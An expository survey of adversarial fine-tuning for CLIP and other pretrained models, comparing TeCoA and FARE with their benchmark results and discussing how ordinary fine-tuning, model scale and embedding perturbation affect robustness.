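Adversarially fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model takes far less compute than training from scratch, but the standard method works badly. On the *Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness Challenge*, a leaderboard for such defences, the original CLIP-B/32 has a clean accuracy of 64.6% and a robust accuracy of 6.6%. Standard adversarial fine-tuning raises robust accuracy only to 10.6% and lowers clean accuracy to 18.5%. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) attributes the collapse to lost alignment between images and text. If the model is trained only to separate ImageNet classes, the image encoder can shift its embeddings until they no longer match any text.

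Chengzhi Mao and colleagues proposed text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA) in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). TeCoA keeps the text encoder fixed and uses its embeddings of the class names as the classifier. With f_k for the cosine similarity between the picture and the sentence for class k, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{i} \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{e^{f_{y_i}(\phi, z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(\phi, z)}}$$

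The attacker looks for an image z near x_i that matches x_i's label poorly compared with the other labels, and training then changes the image encoder to restore the match. This is Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem, except that sentences replace the last layer. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original set-up used two steps of PGD at a radius of 1/255 for ten epochs.

TeCoA's leaderboard entry has a clean accuracy of 56.0% and a robust accuracy of 38.2%. Robust accuracy rose by nearly 32 points, which agrees with the average gain that Mao and colleagues report over ImageNet and 15 other datasets, while clean accuracy fell by 8.6 points. A version that keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns a visual prompt, an addition to the input, reached 53.0% clean accuracy and 32.0% robust accuracy.

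### Holding the embeddings in place

TeCoA trains only against ImageNet class names. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that this training can distort embeddings for other classes. Fine-tuning may also change the lengths of embeddings arbitrarily, because cosine similarity ignores length. Changes in length don't affect zero-shot classification, but they can disrupt a language model that takes CLIP's embeddings as input.

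Their method, fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings (FARE), uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and penalises the largest distance that an attack can put between the new embedding and the old one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

The norm ball includes the unaltered picture, so a small loss also means the picture's embedding has hardly changed. TRADES also compares outputs on clean and attacked pictures, but it computes both with the network being trained, whereas FARE's target stays fixed.

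Schlarmann and colleagues prove that keeping the embedding close also preserves its match with any sentence t:

$$\left|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x), \psi(t))\right| \le \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2} \left\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\right\|_2$$

If an embedding originally has length 10 and moves by 1, its cosine similarity to any other vector can change by at most 0.2. (The published bound divides by the new embedding's length instead, if that is larger.) Unlike TeCoA's loss, the guarantee covers classes absent from the fine-tuning data.

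They fine-tuned CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 encoder with both methods, using ten PGD steps and two passes through ImageNet. The last number in each column heading is the training radius.

| Test | CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 74.9% | 80.2% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet-R, clean | 87.9% | 80.1% | 85.5% | 74.3% | 80.2% |
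| ImageNet-Sketch, clean | 59.6% | 58.4% | 59.7% | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| Average of 13 zero-shot sets, clean | 73.1% | 60.0% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 61.1% |
| ImageNet, attack at 2/255 | 0.0% | 62.3% | 46.1% | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet-R, attack at 2/255 | 0.0% | 58.8% | 56.5% | 59.2% | 61.6% |
| Average of 13, attack at 2/255 | 0.0% | 43.6% | 43.1% | 42.3% | 45.9% |
| Average of 13, attack at 4/255 | 0.0% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 31.9% | 32.4% |

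TeCoA does best on ImageNet because it trains on the labels, but it loses much more accuracy on other datasets. At a radius of 2/255, FARE lowers average clean accuracy by 6 points and TeCoA lowers it by 13. About half of FARE's loss comes from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where accuracy falls from 62.6% to 25.4%.

FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA in the last row is less meaningful than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from PCAM, a two-class test on tissue samples. Both methods score 50% on PCAM without an attack, which is chance, and an encoder that always gives the same answer can keep that score under any attack. At 2/255, however, FARE leads by 3.6 points, and PCAM accounts for only 0.1 of them.

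Among natural shifts, adversarial training had helped most clearly on renditions, but with large pretrained models it did poorly on them. Liu and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 scored 5 points higher on ImageNet-R than its standard version, whereas FARE at 4/255 scored nearly 8 points lower than CLIP. FARE's error rate was about two thirds higher than CLIP's on renditions but less than a fifth higher on ordinary ImageNet pictures. CLIP already recognises most paintings and toys, so adversarial training has less room to improve accuracy on them and more room to reduce it.

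With TeCoA, some of that damage may come from fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, since accuracy on ImageNet-R fell 4.7 points when Radford and colleagues adapted their model to ImageNet without any attacks. That explanation doesn't fit FARE, which doesn't use the labels. This comparison doesn't include results for either method on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so their effect on ordinary new photographs remains unclear.

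Resistance to attack carried over to renditions. Under an attack at 2/255, FARE's 4/255 encoder kept 74% of its correct answers on ImageNet and 77% on ImageNet-R. In *OODRobustBench*, by contrast, the leading CIFAR-10 network was considerably less resistant to attack on shifted data. CLIP's broader training may explain the difference, but the evidence from FARE is limited to one kind of shift.

The robust encoders also protect models built on CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues put them into LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, without retraining it. An attack at 4/255 made the original LLaVA print a chosen sentence every time, but it never succeeded with either encoder trained at that radius. On unattacked images, LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 65.0 with FARE and to 55.2 with TeCoA.

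### Fine-tuning without adversarial training

Most people who fine-tune a pretrained model don't use adversarial attacks in training. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked how fine-tuning without attacks affects robustness to both adversarial perturbations and distribution shift. They started from a ViT-Base network trained on 14 million labelled images and compared seven ways of adapting it, from retraining only the last layer to updating every weight. They fine-tuned 231 models and tested them repeatedly during fine-tuning.

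Li and colleagues tested robustness on five datasets, using 15 steps of PGD at a radius of 1/255. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates for several of the methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% by update 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. The early rise is partly automatic, because the new last layer starts out random and images misclassified before the attack count as failures. The later fall is more informative because clean accuracy didn't fall with it. The researchers think the network first uses its pretrained features and then picks up fragile ones from the new data.

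The decline was most gradual on CIFAR-10, whose classes also occur in the pretraining data, and steep on a dataset of 200 bird species, where the network has to learn finer distinctions. The study also ranks the methods by the area under the curve formed by their best combinations of accuracy and robustness. BitFit, which updates only the bias terms, came first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Compacter, which adds small modules around the attention layers, came first on the three harder datasets, but BitFit scored almost as high on each (0.33 compared with 0.34 on Caltech-256, for example).

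The theoretical argument for why updating more weights should harm robustness is weaker than the experiments. It extends the model of Tsipras and colleagues by doubling the weight of k weak features, but counts each feature's second contribution as new, independent evidence. If fine-tuning doubles every weight, the sign of the sum stays the same for every input, so neither accuracy nor robustness can change.

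To test performance on shifted data, they fine-tuned models on one DomainNet picture style, such as clip art or photographs, and tested them on the others. Accuracy on the unseen styles rose with ordinary accuracy, levelled off below it, and declined only slightly at the end. Retraining only the last layer gave the lowest accuracy, about 61%, and updating all the weights gave the highest, about 73%.

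This result is compatible with CLIP's loss of robustness when Radford and colleagues adapted it to ImageNet. CLIP already had a working zero-shot classifier that did well on shifted data, while Li and colleagues' networks started with no classifier for the new task, so almost any training improved both accuracies. Li and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning can reduce resistance to attack while accuracy on shifted data holds steady. They did not test adversarially trained models, which they leave to future work.

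### Whether scale reduces the cost

More data and larger models seem to reduce the loss of accuracy from adversarial training but not eliminate it. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust network in April 2026 was still about 1 to 6 points less accurate than standard networks, depending on which standard network it is compared with. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the much larger ConvNeXt-L lost less standard accuracy than ResNet-50, but only slightly less accuracy on ImageNetV2. ConvNeXt-L is also a newer design, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

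Ordinary pretraining doesn't make a model resistant to adversarial attack, even at very large scale. CLIP was trained on 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, and its accuracy under a 2/255 attack was still zero. Fine-tuning it with FARE for two passes through ImageNet raised its average accuracy under attack to 43%, using about 0.2% of the original training computation. This result shows little about the effect of using attacks throughout pretraining, which would take roughly eleven times CLIP's original computation with ten attack steps per update.

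Newer methods mostly try to preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) penalizes predictions under attack that depart from the original model's, and reports average gains of 5 points in robust accuracy and nearly 9 in clean accuracy over the best earlier method. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026), AdvFLYP returns to training on web images and captions instead of class labels, and keeps both embeddings and predictions close to the original model's. That paper's own method limits the drift of each image's embedding based on how the original text encoder responds around it.

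If a new method beats TeCoA trained with its original settings, part of its lead may come from the training recipe. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* notes that TeCoA itself improved when Schlarmann and colleagues switched to ten attack steps, two passes through the data and a different optimiser.

### Perturbed word embeddings

Adversarial training has a better reputation for ordinary accuracy with language models than with image models. FreeLB (2019) perturbs word embeddings instead of the words themselves, and reports higher accuracy on ordinary language tasks. In its general form, such training solves the same min-max problem as for images, but adds the perturbation to the embeddings instead of the pixels.

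Anyone can save an image whose pixels have changed by a few levels, but a slightly altered word embedding usually matches no word, so nobody could type it. The attack therefore works mainly as regularisation, making the model's output smoother around real sentences, and its designer can choose whatever radius gives the best accuracy. Kireev and colleagues' RLAT similarly perturbed features that might match no actual image, and Mao and colleagues' visual words made image representations discrete, like text.

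Better accuracy on familiar text doesn't guarantee effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted text beyond what accuracy on familiar text predicts. Radford and colleagues cite two relevant studies from 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining improved relative robustness in sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is positive or negative. Miller and colleagues tested question-answering models on text from new sources and found little evidence of effective robustness, much as Taori and colleagues had with images. Neither study isolates the effect of perturbing embeddings. That would require comparing models trained with and without the perturbations, at equal accuracy on familiar text, on text from sources that neither had seen.
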